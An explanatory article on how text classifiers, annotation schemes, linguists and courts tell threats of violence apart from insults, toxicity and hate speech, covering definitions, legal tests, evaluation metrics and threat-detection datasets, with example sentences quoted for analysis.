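# Telling threats of violence apart from offensive language, toxicity and hate speech in text classification

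## What the categories mean and how a classifier learns them

Text classification is the automatic sorting of writing into fixed categories. Email providers use it to catch spam. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and game companies use it to find abuse, because they receive far more messages than their staff could read. Most abuse detectors are built to find something broad, such as rudeness or hatred. Threats of violence don't fit neatly into these categories, because a person can make a threat without using rude words, and most rude people don't threaten anyone.

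A threat, in the everyday sense, is a statement that expresses an intention to harm a target. Linguists and courts disagree about whether it must also aim to frighten or coerce. Classification depends on expressed intent, the intention the words convey, because readers can't tell from a comment what its author really plans to do. An explicit threat states the harm in direct violent words, while an implicit threat leaves the reader to infer it. Someone who says that other people should harm the target, or that the target ought to be harmed, is calling for violence, also known as incitement. Someone who applauds violence by others is endorsing it, and in both cases the speaker doesn't express an intention to do the harm themselves.

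Offensive language is rude, vulgar or insulting wording. Offensiveness depends mostly on the words and how the reader feels, while abuse has a strong element of intention. Yin and Zubiaga (2022) draw roughly this distinction in *Hidden behind the obvious*. Hate speech is abuse that attacks people for who they are, for example for their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, so calling a colleague an idiot is not hate speech, however foul the wording.

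Toxicity is the loosest of these terms. It is widely used largely because of Perspective, a free comment-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for threat, insult, profanity and identity attack. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw gave each of these a one-sentence definition and never explained how they relate to toxicity as a whole.

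### Why the label matters

In England and Wales, the difference between a threat and an insult can decide whether a message is a crime. Under section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a person who sends a threat of death or serious harm faces up to five years in prison if they meant a reader to fear that someone would carry it out, or were reckless about that. Offensive speech has much more protection. *Communications Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, states that freedom of expression covers speech that offends, shocks and disturbs. Prosecutors can charge someone for the offensiveness of a message only if it is "grossly offensive", and a senior prosecutor must normally approve the charge. Threatening messages need no such approval, unless the target is a Member of Parliament or another prominent person. So if a police officer files a threat as "offensive",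 the case must meet a higher threshold and will normally need a senior prosecutor's approval.

Platforms also have to respond differently to threats and insults. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, as the Romanian regulator ANCOM summarises it, requires a hosting company to alert the authorities promptly when it suspects a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. "Threat" here means danger, so the duty covers more than threatening messages, but an insult alone does not trigger it. Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the rule for Facebook, likewise provides for removing posts, disabling accounts and working with the police where the company sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Threats can also be urgent without being rude. A moderator who reviews the rudest messages first will read "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" last, even though it names a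 day.

### Six sentences, two questions

That sentence and five other invented ones show how the categories come apart.

| Sentence | Kind | Offensive in wording? | Expresses an intention to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday." | Polite implicit threat | No | Yes, by implication |
| "I am going to kill you." | Plain death threat | No | Yes |
| "You are a fucking moron." | Profane insult | Yes | No |
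| "Immigrants are cockroaches." | Dehumanising remark about a group | Yes | No |
| "This deadline is killing me." | Harmless violent idiom | No | No |
| "Somebody should break his legs." | Call for violence | No | No, the speaker leaves it to others |

The death threat has a "No" in the first column because its wording contains no insult or obscenity. Most people would still find the message appalling, and some annotation schemes count every threat as offensive for that reason. The two properties vary independently, so adding "you bastard" to the end would change the first answer to yes without changing the second.

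The "Yes" for the office sentence in the table assumes a hostile sender. The same sentence would be kind coming from a friend with lunch plans, and the text alone is often not enough to tell the two apart. Meta's rule therefore requires two signs before moderators remove a veiled threat. One must be in the statement itself, such as implied knowledge of where the target works or how they commute. The other must come from outside it, such as a report from the target.

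Real posts show the same gap between wording and purpose. Yin and Zubiaga checked three collections of labelled posts against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. In one collection, 2,163 of the 2,927 abusive posts contained no word from either list, and 583 of the 2,054 posts with a listed word were neither abusive nor offensive. Abuse is a wider category than threat, so these counts don't measure how often threats contain no slurs or swear words, but they do suggest that a word list is a poor way to find out what a speaker means to do.

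### From human labels to a decision

A threat detector can be built from hand-written rules, but simple rules make mistakes. A rule that flags any form of the word "kill", for example, would also flag "This deadline is killing me". The usual alternative is supervised machine learning, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as learning a mapping from texts to classes from hand-labelled examples. Researchers first write an annotation scheme, which contains the labels, their definitions and instructions for the human coders. The coders then use it to label some thousands of texts. A learning algorithm looks for features of these texts that predict the coders' labels, and the resulting classifier uses those features to label texts that no coder has seen.

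One of the simplest such algorithms, naive Bayes, shows the mechanics well. It ignores word order and computes, for each class,

P(class) × P(word 1 | class) × P(word 2 | class) × …

The first term is the share of training texts in that class. Each later term estimates how often the word appears in that class's texts. The classifier picks the class with the largest product. If *kill* is common in the threats and rare elsewhere, it makes the classifier more likely to label any sentence containing it a threat. But every word of the office sentence is typical of ordinary messages about meetings. Newer classifiers use neural networks that consider word order and context, and they do far better, but a supervised one still learns its categories from the coders' labels.

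The definitions in the annotation scheme are therefore very important. *GameTox*, a scheme for game chat that appears in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), counts a message as toxic if it contains identity-based hate, a threat, extremism, an insult or anything else that harms reasonable enjoyment of the game. If a classifier is trained on that single toxic-or-not label, "I am going to kill you" and "You are a fucking moron" are both labelled "toxic", and nothing in the training data marks the first as a threat and the second as an insult.

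Coders' instructions can also differ from the published definition. Perspective's definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme let coders apply the label for either reason alone. The model learned from those labels rather than from the definition.

Most classifiers output a score, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as positive. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, set its Perspective plug-in to reject any comment with a toxicity score above 0.8 unless the publisher picked another number. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a machine learning course, treats the score as a probability, so 0.75 would mean a 75% likelihood that the text is positive. Scores often can't be read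 that way. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's scores don't correspond to how severe a comment is or to how common such comments are, and that researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

If a threat classifier gives the death threat 0.97, the deadline sentence 0.55 and the office sentence 0.30, a threshold of 0.8 catches only the death threat. Lowering it to 0.5 adds a false alarm about the deadline, and lowering it to 0.25 flags all three sentences. No threshold catches both threats without also flagging the deadline idiom, because the idiom scores higher than the office threat. Moving the threshold only lets a developer trade missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse.

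### One label or several

Annotation schemes also differ in how many labels a text may have. In a mutually exclusive scheme, each text gets exactly one. The schemes listed in *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, include one with three labels: hate speech, offensive language and normal, meaning neither of the other two. Its definition of hate speech mentions threats, but only against groups. It defines offensive language as rude, hurtful or obscene language used to upset or embarrass people. An annotator who read these definitions literally would have to label a polite threat against one person "normal".

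In a hierarchical scheme, annotators answer questions in order. For *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, they decided whether a tweet was hateful and, if it was, whether the hate was explicit or implicit. This works well only when the lower categories are kinds of the upper one. If annotators must label a message offensive before they are asked whether it is a threat, one who judges "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" inoffensive never reaches the question about threats.

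Multi-label schemes avoid both problems by allowing each text to have no labels, one or several. Ross (2025) notes in University of Edinburgh lecture slides that developers usually treat this as a set of independent yes-or-no problems, one for each label. "I am going to kill you, you bastard" can then be labelled as both a threat and an insult, and the office sentence as only a threat. This makes more work for the coders, who have to consider every label for every text.

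### Counting the mistakes

To test a classifier, researchers compare its decisions with human labels on texts that it did not train on. Jurafsky and Martin call these the gold labels, and for the purposes of the test they are the truth, even where the coders got it wrong. Take a collection of 1,000 comments, 10 of them threats. The prevalence of threats, their share of all the texts, is then 1%. A classifier flags 12 comments, with this result:

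| | Threat (gold label) | Not a threat (gold label) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 984 |

Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. That sounds splendid until one notices that a classifier which never flags anything would also score 99%. For rare classes researchers therefore turn to other measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly threats: 6 / 12 = 0.50.
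- Recall is the share of true threats that the classifier flagged: 6 / 10 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a classifier cannot buy a good F1 with high recall and hopeless precision.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes. F1 for the "not a threat" class is 0.995, so macro-F1 is 0.77.

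The last figure, macro-F1, can make the classifier look better at finding threats than it is. Macro-F1 is used because it gives a small class the same weight as a large one, but here the high score on the easy class still raises the average well above the score on threats. Even the classifier that flags nothing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50. When a paper gives only macro-F1, a reader cannot tell how well the system finds threats.

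Prevalence matters just as much. In a test collection of 500 threats and 500 other comments, the same classifier, making mistakes at the same rates, will flag 300 threats and about 3 harmless comments, for a precision of 99%. In a million comments with 100 threats among them, it will find 60 threats and raise roughly 6,000 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 1%. Researchers often enrich their collections with threats because coders would otherwise read for weeks and find very few. Precision measured on such a collection is a poor guide to precision in a live comment section.

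Kappa measures something else: how far human coders agree with each other, after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The table above can serve again if its rows become a second coder in place of the classifier. One coder marks 10 comments as threats, the other marks 12, and they share 6. They agree on 99% of the comments. But two people who scattered that many threat labels at random would agree on about 97.8% of them anyway, because nearly everything is harmless. Kappa comes out at 0.54.

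In *ParsHate*, annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 on whether it was implicit hate. Annotators have to make the same sort of inference to identify an implicit threat, so the gold labels for implicit threats are likely to be unreliable too.

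## How linguists, courts and dataset builders define a threat

Linguists usually define threats using speech-act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. *Who threatens who?* (Bojsen-Møller, 2025) summarises three aspects of an utterance that the philosopher J. L. Austin separated. The locution is the act of saying the words. The illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, such as promising, warning or threatening. The perlocution is the effect on the audience, such as fear.

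Austin's distinction helps explain why rudeness and threat vary independently. Offensiveness belongs mostly to the locution (the words themselves) and the perlocution (their effect on the hearer). A threat is an illocution (an act performed in speaking), and a speaker can make one in foul or polite language.

### Threats, warnings and insults

The philosopher John Searle sorted illocutions into five kinds (Christensen, 2019, *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*). Commissives commit the speaker to a future course of action, expressives convey the speaker's state of mind, and directives try to get the hearer to do something. The other two kinds, assertives and declarations, matter less here. Searle classed threats as commissives, alongside promises, but a promise is to do something *for* the hearer and a threat is to do something *to* them. An insult fits better among the expressives.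 "You are a fucking moron" expresses the speaker's opinion of the hearer without committing the speaker to any action.

Warnings are harder to tell from threats, because both mention a future harm. According to Christensen, a person who warns, unlike one who threatens, has no influence over the harm and doesn't want it to happen. "That ice won't hold you" is a warning on both counts. But people often phrase threats as warnings. *In the wake of hate*, a study of anonymous threats from the 2016 US presidential election, gives the constructed example "If you move here, you might wake up to a nasty surprise!" Since the sentence doesn't say who would arrange the surprise, its writer could later claim it was friendly advice.

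Christensen uses counts from real cases to reject the view of some linguists that threats are directives, meaning attempts to make the hearer do something, such as pay up or keep quiet. Only about a quarter of the 470 American threats that the linguist Tammy Gales collected set a condition, and the share was similar in a separate collection of 301 threats. In a set of 51 messages, it was 37%. The threat "We will kill all of you", from a real letter, gives the victims nothing to comply with.

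Fraser (1998), in *Threatening Revisited*, gave a definition that later forensic linguists, who study language as legal evidence, have built on. As Christensen quotes it, the speaker must intend to express:

1. an intention to commit an act, or to see that someone else commits it;
2. a belief that the result will be bad for the addressee;
3. an intention to intimidate the addressee by making them aware of the planned act.

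Gales later added a condition about the threat's effect on the recipient. In the version that Bojsen-Møller quotes, a serious threat must be under the speaker's control, and it must be intended to frighten or intimidate the recipient and actually do so. If the target laughs at a death threat, it still counts as a threat under Fraser's definition but not under Gales's. A court can ask a witness whether they were afraid, but an annotator reading an isolated comment can't, so Gales's condition is of little use for labelling text.

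Fraser's conditions also assume that the speaker is addressing the target, but people often threaten someone who isn't there. In the 50 Danish criminal cases that Bojsen-Møller studied, 78% of the recipients were also victims and 17% were other people. The remaining 5% of threats were social media posts with an open audience. In one case a man told someone other than the victim that he was going to shoot "him". Prosecutors could still charge this as a threat, because the victim would probably hear about it.

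### How a polite sentence can threaten

Christensen argues that, in the right circumstances, a speaker can convey a threat by mentioning just one of the conditions for making one. Requests work the same way. "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's reach, but hearers take it as a request because a request to pass the salt only makes sense if they are able to pass it. For a threat, the speaker must predict a future act, the hearer must believe that the speaker can bring it about, and the speaker must believe that the hearer doesn't want it. The speaker must also want the hearer to take the prediction seriously, and the whole utterance must count as an attempt to intimidate.

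"I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" fits this analysis well. It includes a future time and implies that the speaker can get close to the target, which Christensen calls the proximity condition. It contains nothing about harm or whether the target would welcome the visit, so readers have to infer both from the relationship between the two people.

Written threats are often indirect. Christensen collected 68 written messages that Danish prosecutors had charged as threats, from 22 cases in the higher courts, and classed 75% of them as indirect. In one stalking case, the defendant sent 14 threatening messages without ever stating what harm he meant. In one message he wrote only that there were two hours left. Leaving out the harm may make a threat worse, because victims imagine whatever they fear most.

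Fraser thought it virtually impossible to determine with certainty when someone has made a threat. Christensen disagrees and argues that linguists can often identify even indirect threats quite easily, since the Danish courts did not seem to hesitate over them. That evidence is limited because, as Christensen acknowledges, the collection contained only messages that courts had accepted as threats. It can't show how often a suspicious reader would mistake an innocent message for a threat. The judges also knew the history between the two people, whereas a coder usually has only one comment. Storey (1995), in *The language of threats*, doubted that anyone could write a definition of "threat" that works without context.

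### Expressed intent and real plans

One objection to labelling threats is that nobody can read intent from text alone. Vidgen and colleagues raised it in 2019. The linguist Roger Shuy, whom Bojsen-Møller quotes, had written years earlier that linguistics "cannot penetrate the inner motives and thoughts of the human mind".

Hurt and Grant (2018), in *Pledging to harm*, give a good reason to take the objection seriously. They compared 14 texts in which people described violence they were going to commit. In six cases the writer then took some action, up to and including an attack, while in the other eight the writer took no known steps. Hurt and Grant call these texts pledges to harm rather than direct threats because the writers were addressing readers other than their intended victims. Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014, appears in both groups because he acted on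 some of the violence in his manifesto but not the rest.

Hurt and Grant found that words for violent acts and their results were more common in unrealised pledges, at 26 per 1,000 words, than in realised pledges, which led to attacks and had 6 per 1,000. Two authors supplied many of the violent verbs in the unrealised group, but even without them that group used such verbs more than twice as often as the realised group. The unrealised pledges were also over six times as likely to place the violence in the future. Four of the six authors who acted used guns, but verbs such as "shoot" and "open fire" appeared only in the unrealised pledges.

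Fourteen texts, totaling about 4,200 words, are far too few to support a rule for predicting attacks. Hurt and Grant also warn that inaction doesn't prove a lack of intent, because practical obstacles may have stopped someone who intended to attack. But their results are a strong reason not to treat a threat classifier's score as a measure of danger. The texts with the more violent vocabulary, which a classifier would probably detect more easily, described attacks that their writers never attempted, as far as anyone knows.

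The usual reply to the objection is that coders judge expressed intent, so they don't need to know what the author is planning, just as anyone can recognise a promise without knowing whether the speaker will keep it. Speech-act theory supports this reply. A threat can frighten its target even if the speaker is bluffing, so Christensen requires only that the speaker wants the hearer to believe it. The reply resolves the problem of secret plans, but not that the same words can express different intentions to readers who know different things. Courts have had to address that problem in detail.

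### What courts look for

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, but not what American lawyers call true threats. The term comes from the Supreme Court's *Watts v. United States* (1969). The defendant, an 18-year-old man, had joined a discussion about police brutality at a rally in Washington in 1966. He told the group that he was due for an army medical and wasn't going. He said that if they ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L ...", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president.

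The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it considered the remark political hyperbole. The judges took into account that the defendant spoke during a political debate, that his statement was conditional on joining the army, which he had sworn never to do, and that his listeners laughed. They agreed with him that his only offence was "a kind of very crude offensive method" of opposing the president. In text classification terms, the Court changed the label from threat to offensive language. Most coders who saw only the transcript would probably have made the same mistake as the jury, because the sentence has a speaker, a weapon and a named target.

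The U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned hundreds of Facebook messages that Billy Counterman had sent to a singer he had never met. He opened a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were polite, such as one asking whether she wanted anything from the store. Others suggested that he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"), and in the most hostile ones he told her to die. He did not say he would hurt her in any of the messages the Court quoted, but she was frightened enough to stop walking alone and to cancel performances.

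The Court treated the meaning of the messages and the guilt of their author as separate questions. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, whatever the author was thinking, which is very close to the standard of expressed intent that coders use. But to punish the author, prosecutors must also prove that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Colorado had shown only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, so the Court set aside the ruling that had upheld his conviction. A label that records what a text conveys can't establish recklessness, because that depends on facts about the author.

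The Court also gave an example of a statement that is not a true threat: "I am going to kill you for showing up late". The first six words alone are a plain death threat, but the rest turn it into a joke. In a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that communities have different norms about when angry hyperbole goes too far, and that outsiders are more likely to misinterpret the language of religious and cultural minorities. She was worried about juries, but coders face a similar risk when they label posts from communities they don't know.

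In the United Kingdom, the threatening communications offence in the *Online Safety Act 2023* has been in force since January 31, 2024. It concerns the fear of anyone who encounters the message, whether or not they are the target. The feared attacker can be someone other than the sender, so "My brother will break your legs" can qualify. The Act's definition of serious harm includes serious financial loss as well as grievous injury and rape, so a detector for violent threats would cover only part of the offence.

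Danish law puts less weight on what any particular reader felt. The words must be "fit" to cause serious fear, and around half of the judgments Bojsen-Møller read did not mention how the victim reacted.

| Test | Speaker | Hearer | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser | Intends to express a harmful plan and to intimidate | Would find the act unwelcome, but need not be afraid | Many factors bear on whether a threat is serious |
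| Gales | Controls the harm and intends to frighten | Must actually feel fear or intimidation | Central to the interpretation |
| *Watts* | The Court left open whether he must mean to do it | Laughter is evidence against a threat | Political debate and an unlikely condition point to hyperbole |
| *Counterman* | Must be at least reckless | What the words convey to the recipient decides | Separates threats from jokes and exaggeration |
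| *Online Safety Act 2023* | Must intend fear or be reckless about it | Anyone who encounters the message | The section has no separate test |

### Four definitions in computing

Dataset builders have to turn these ideas into instructions that coders can apply to thousands of short texts. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) relabels old data to build a benchmark for threat detection, and reviews earlier definitions. It attributes the narrowest one to Hammer (2014), in *Detecting Threats of Violence in Online Discussions Using Bigrams of Important Words*, under which a text must contain an aggressor, a violent verb and a specific target. Treating this rule as a definition is perhaps unfair, since people had already labelled Hammer's sentences by hand as threats or not. The rule is closer to a description of the clues his detector used.

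*BREE-HD* (Kumbale, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of tweets that separates threats from non-threats and sexist tweets from non-sexist ones. Bruni and colleagues report that it defines a threat as a statement expressing an intention to inflict harm. This is the shortest of the four definitions and is close to the everyday meaning of "threat".

Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, used the World Health Organization's definition of violence for InViS, a dataset of posts that coders labelled for violence. The definition covers the deliberate use or threat of physical force or power against oneself, another person or a group, when that force causes, or is very likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm or deprivation. Coders therefore required both a threat or use of force and a high likelihood of some harm.

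Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a statement intended to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce the target into doing or not doing something.

| Component | Hammer's rule | *BREE-HD* | InViS | *ThreatCore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | An aggressor must appear in the text | The speaker, by implication | The speaker or other people, but not an army the speaker can't command | Not specified |
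| Violent act | A violent verb must appear | Any harm | Physical force or power | Harm, injury or punishment |
| Target | A specific one must appear | Not specified | Oneself, another person or a group | A person, organisation, country or other entity |
| Intimidation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required, or else coercion |
| Likelihood of harm | Not required | Not required | High, but psychological harm is enough | Not required |

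Chen and colleagues count psychological harm toward the likelihood requirement in InViS, so coders don't have to judge whether the author could really carry out a threat. "I am going to kill you" qualifies even from the other side of the world, since it is likely to distress the reader. The likelihood requirement therefore does little to narrow the category for direct threats. Distress alone isn't enough, though. Chen and colleagues accept that a racist post in their collection, in which the author boasts of a theft, might cause psychological harm to some readers, but they did not label it as violent because it neither used nor threatened force. The force requirement is what separates violence from merely offensive content in InViS.

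They make an odd exception for violence by states. An ordinary user's post saying that the United States should invade Canada and kill everyone does not count as a violent threat, because that user can't deploy the army. The same post from the president could count. The exception is reasonable up to a point, but it means that identical texts can need different labels, and a classifier given only the text can't label both correctly.

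A bigger problem is that *ThreatCore* requires intimidation or coercion. If a threat must push the target towards a specific action, most of the threats Gales collected don't qualify, because they set no condition. Bruni and colleagues probably don't mean it that strictly, and one can read "intimidate" as sufficient by itself. But even the looser reading leaves out some pledges to harm. Tyrelle Shaw, whose writing Hurt and Grant studied, blogged about his plan to hit over a million Asian women in the face with a stick, and then injured four women in New York. He wasn't writing to his victims, and it's unclear whether he mainly wanted to intimidate them.

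Courts have good reason to care about intimidation, because much of the damage a threat does is the fear it causes. For labelling text, the requirement seems to be a mistake, because coders must infer a second intention that is usually less evident in the wording than the intention to harm. Bruni and colleagues don't apply it consistently either. Their descriptions of explicit and implicit threats mention only an intent to inflict harm, not an intent to frighten or coerce. Coders who followed these descriptions would label Shaw's post as an explicit threat.

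The choice of definition makes no difference for the clearest examples. "I am going to kill you" is a threat under all four definitions, while "You are a fucking moron" and "Immigrants are cockroaches" are threats under none, since neither mentions a harmful act. "This deadline is killing me" could count as a threat only under Hammer's rule, and only if a program treats a deadline as an aggressor. The sentence about waiting outside the office is not a threat under Hammer's rule because it has no violent verb. *ThreatCore* would class it as an implicit threat, which lacks violent vocabulary and may depend on outside context. *BREE-HD*'s definition would include it if the coder infers an intention to harm. The InViS rule could include it too, but Chen and colleagues report that implied threats were one of the main sources of disagreement among their coders.

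### Calls for violence and endorsements

The definitions differ much more on "Somebody should break his legs." In Searle's terms, the sentence works as a directive because it urges other people to act and commits the speaker to nothing. But Fraser's definition includes speakers who will have someone else do the harm, so a gang leader who says this to his men while the target listens has made a threat. A stranger who writes it in a comment section has no such control over other people and has only called for violence.

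American law also distinguishes incitement from threats. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that incitement is speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Recklessness is not enough to punish incitement. The Court requires more proof of intent for incitement than for threats because incitement is so close to strong political advocacy, which the law must protect. A dataset that puts calls for violence and threats under one label mixes statements that American courts judge by different standards.

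Courts have also treated calls for violence as threats. In a separate opinion in *Watts*, Justice William Douglas listed earlier convictions under the same law against threatening the president. One was for displaying posters that urged passers-by to hang President Roosevelt, and a court upheld that conviction.

Chen and colleagues make a similar choice in InViS. They count "Hang the traitors" and "Kill every liberal" as political violence, so they would presumably also count the sentence about breaking legs. This is hard to reconcile with their exception for states, since an ordinary user has no more power to organise a hanging than an invasion. Their coders disagreed about hypothetical calls of the form "If X happens, then people should Y". *BREE-HD*'s definition, read literally, excludes all such sentences because the speaker expresses no intention to act. Hammer's rule could include or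 exclude them, depending on whether "somebody" counts as an aggressor.

*ThreatCore* is the most puzzling case. Bruni and colleagues treat "He needs to be tortured" as an explicit threat but "Lock her up!" as a non-threat, because the latter lacks explicit intent to harm or coerce. Neither sentence commits the speaker to anything, and neither is obviously an attempt to intimidate its target. If anything, "Lock her up!" fits their written definition of a threat better, since that definition includes punishment.

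The coders also classed a post saying that non-binary people need to be shot as an explicit threat, and "Arrest and remove the illegitimate bastard" as a non-threat. They seem to have followed an unwritten rule that a call for bodily violence is a threat and a call for arrest or prison isn't. A moderator might well want that rule, but it depends on the kind of harm, whereas the published definition depends on announcing harm and on the purpose behind it. A classifier that followed the published definition would label "He needs to be tortured" a non-threat, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

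Endorsements of violence should be easier to separate from threats, at least when the violence is over. Christensen points out that nobody can threaten a person with something that has already happened, although they can threaten to repeat it. "He had it coming", said about a man in hospital after a beating, expresses approval but doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything. Adding "and you're next" makes it a threat to whoever reads it.

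Not all datasets make this distinction. According to Chen and colleagues, the YouTube Threat Corpus, an older collection of comments, counts sentences that express sympathy with violence along with threats. In InViS, they leave out plain reports of violence, such as a post about a mosque shooting, because the writer doesn't endorse or support the attack. By that reasoning, a post cheering the shooting might be included, although neither of the two requirements for InViS concerns approval.

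## Datasets labelled only for violent threats

The simplest way to stop coders from mixing up threats and insults is to ask them only about threats. Several groups have done this since 2013, mostly with tweets and YouTube comments. Insults should then get the same "not a threat" label as neutral comments, but in practice this depends on what the researchers told the coders to count as a threat.

### Threatening tweets in Dutch

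In 2013, about 40 Dutch police officers were monitoring Twitter for messages like "I'll blow up the school" and checking around 200 threatening tweets a day (DutchNews.nl, *Every day Dutch police check 200 threatening tweets*, 2013). Oostdijk and van Halteren, two linguists in Nijmegen, tried to automate the search in *N-Gram-Based Recognition of Threatening Tweets* (2013). They defined a threat as a declared intention to kill or injure someone, damage their property or harm their animals. They excluded verbal abuse by itself and tweets meant only to annoy or alarm. They took their examples from a website that collected death threats from Twitter, and discarded those that didn't meet their definition.

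They built two detectors. The first uses handwritten word patterns, about 3,100 that suggest a threat and 13,000 that cancel a false match. The cancelling patterns are necessary because a Dutch verb like *afmaken* can mean finishing someone off or finishing one's homework. The second detector learned its patterns from the collected tweets. On new threats from the same website, the first detector found 85% and the second 90%.

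The results were much worse on a million random tweets. Precision was 12% for the handwritten patterns and 7% for the learned ones, whose recall also fell to 56%. Oostdijk and van Halteren had the impression that threats against schools and famous people were overrepresented on the website, while most threats in the random sample came from quarrels between individuals and were often bluster. Even the handwritten patterns flagged about 7,500 of the million tweets. The Dutch were sending at least four million tweets a day, so 40 officers would have had some 30,000 to read daily.

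The same two linguists then added a simple parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. *Threat detection in online discussions* (Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2016) reports a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59 for the improved system. About three in five of the tweets it flagged were still not threats, and it missed about two in five of the real ones.

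Another Dutch study found that violent words alone rarely indicate a threat. Spitters, Eendebak and colleagues (2014), in *Threat detection in tweets with trigger patterns and contextual cues*, collected 74,330 tweets that each contained at least one of 172 trigger words, such as the Dutch for "stab", "shoot" or "bomb". Volunteers read a sample and judged only about 2.2% to be threats. The trigger "9mm", for example, can refer to a pistol or to rainfall. When the researchers ranked the tweets by the words and patterns around the triggers, 37.6% of the top 1,000 were threats, though the volunteers considered 13.5% to be strong ones.

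### The YouTube threat corpus

The best-known English dataset consists of comments on YouTube videos about subjects such as halal slaughter, immigration, jihad and Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right terrorist who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. The version that Wester and colleagues used has 28,643 sentences from 9,845 comments. Coders labelled 1,384 of the sentences (4.8%) as threats, and 992 of the 5,483 commenters had posted at least one threat.

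The label also covers calls for violence and sympathy with it. *Automatic Detection of Hateful Comments in Online Discussion* (Hammer, 2017) adds that coders counted violent passages copied from the Bible or the Quran. Coders labelled a sentence not violent if they found it impossible to decide. One YouTube commenter asked whether readers needed a solution and, in the next sentence, proposed dropping a nuclear bomb on Mecca. The coders labelled the second sentence a threat, although the commenter was presumably calling for someone else to drop the bomb.

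"Breivik" was among the strongest predictors of a violent sentence in Hammer's model because some commenters supported what he had done. "Deport" and "deported" were also strong predictors, although deportation isn't violence in the usual sense. Perhaps the coders labelled some calls for deportation as violent, or perhaps the people who wanted immigrants deported also tended to want them dead. In either case, the model partly learned to recognise hostility to immigrants.

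#### How well the coders agreed

A second person labelled 120 of the sentences and agreed with the main coder on 98% of them. Wester and colleagues call these comments, but Hammer gives a more detailed description, of 100 non-violent sentences and 20 violent ones. Raw agreement would be a weak test on the full corpus, where threats are so rare that a coder who marked every sentence as harmless would match the main coder on about 95% of them.

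The sample of 120 is a harder test than that because a sixth of its sentences were violent, so the same coder would score only 83%. If each coder found 20 threats, as Hammer seems to mean, they disagreed on just two sentences and kappa is about 0.94, which is excellent agreement. But 20 violent sentences are very few, and a sample this small probably includes hardly any of the borderline sentences that coders tend to disagree on.

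#### Word pairs and grammar

Hammer reported in 2014 that his detector missed about 10% of the threats when he set it to raise false alarms on 5% of the other sentences. The corpus then had 24,840 sentences, and harmless ones outnumbered violent ones by about 16 to 1. At that ratio, even a 5% false alarm rate means that many of the flagged sentences are harmless. The counts in his longer paper imply that only 57% of them were violent.

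The detector first picks out about 300 words whose presence correlates with the violent label. It then looks for pairs of these words in a sentence and gives more weight to pairs that are closer together. With *d* words between them, the weight is 1 / (*d* + 1), so "I" and "kill" in "I will kill" get a weight of ½. A statistical model then estimates the probability that the sentence is violent. The model missed 13.9% of the violent sentences when it used single words alone and 9.7% when it used the weighted pairs. Pairs can also link words that are far apart, as in Hammer's example "I would love to see them die", although that sentence expresses a wish and not an intention to act.

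Wester and colleagues, who included Hammer, tested whether information about grammar and meaning would improve the results further. They gave classifiers the words of each sentence, alone and in runs of two or three, then added grammatical features, such as parts of speech and the relation between a verb and its object. They also tried grouping words by meaning, using the lexical database WordNet, or by the words they appear near in news text. None of these additions beat the best set of plain word features. On 5,685 sentences that the classifiers hadn't seen, the best F1 was 0.6885, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64, so the classifier missed about 100 of the 281 threats. Hammer's published counts give a similar F1, about 0.70, on the earlier version of the corpus.

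The result may reflect the tools of 2016 as much as the importance of vocabulary in threats, because a parser needs reasonably tidy sentences and YouTube comments are full of slang and misspellings. Wester and colleagues found that the messy text had caused problems for their software. They also traced some false alarms to comments that used several typically threatening words in a harmless context. Adding more word features of the same kind won't do much to prevent those mistakes, because people also use these words in real threats.

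*Individual vs. Group Violent Threats Classification in Online Discussions* (Ashraf, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) uses the corpus to classify YouTube threats by whether they target an individual or a group. Its best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.85. The distinction helps to separate threats from hate speech, because coders who label the threat first and then its target don't have to treat a threat against one person as a lesser kind of hate.

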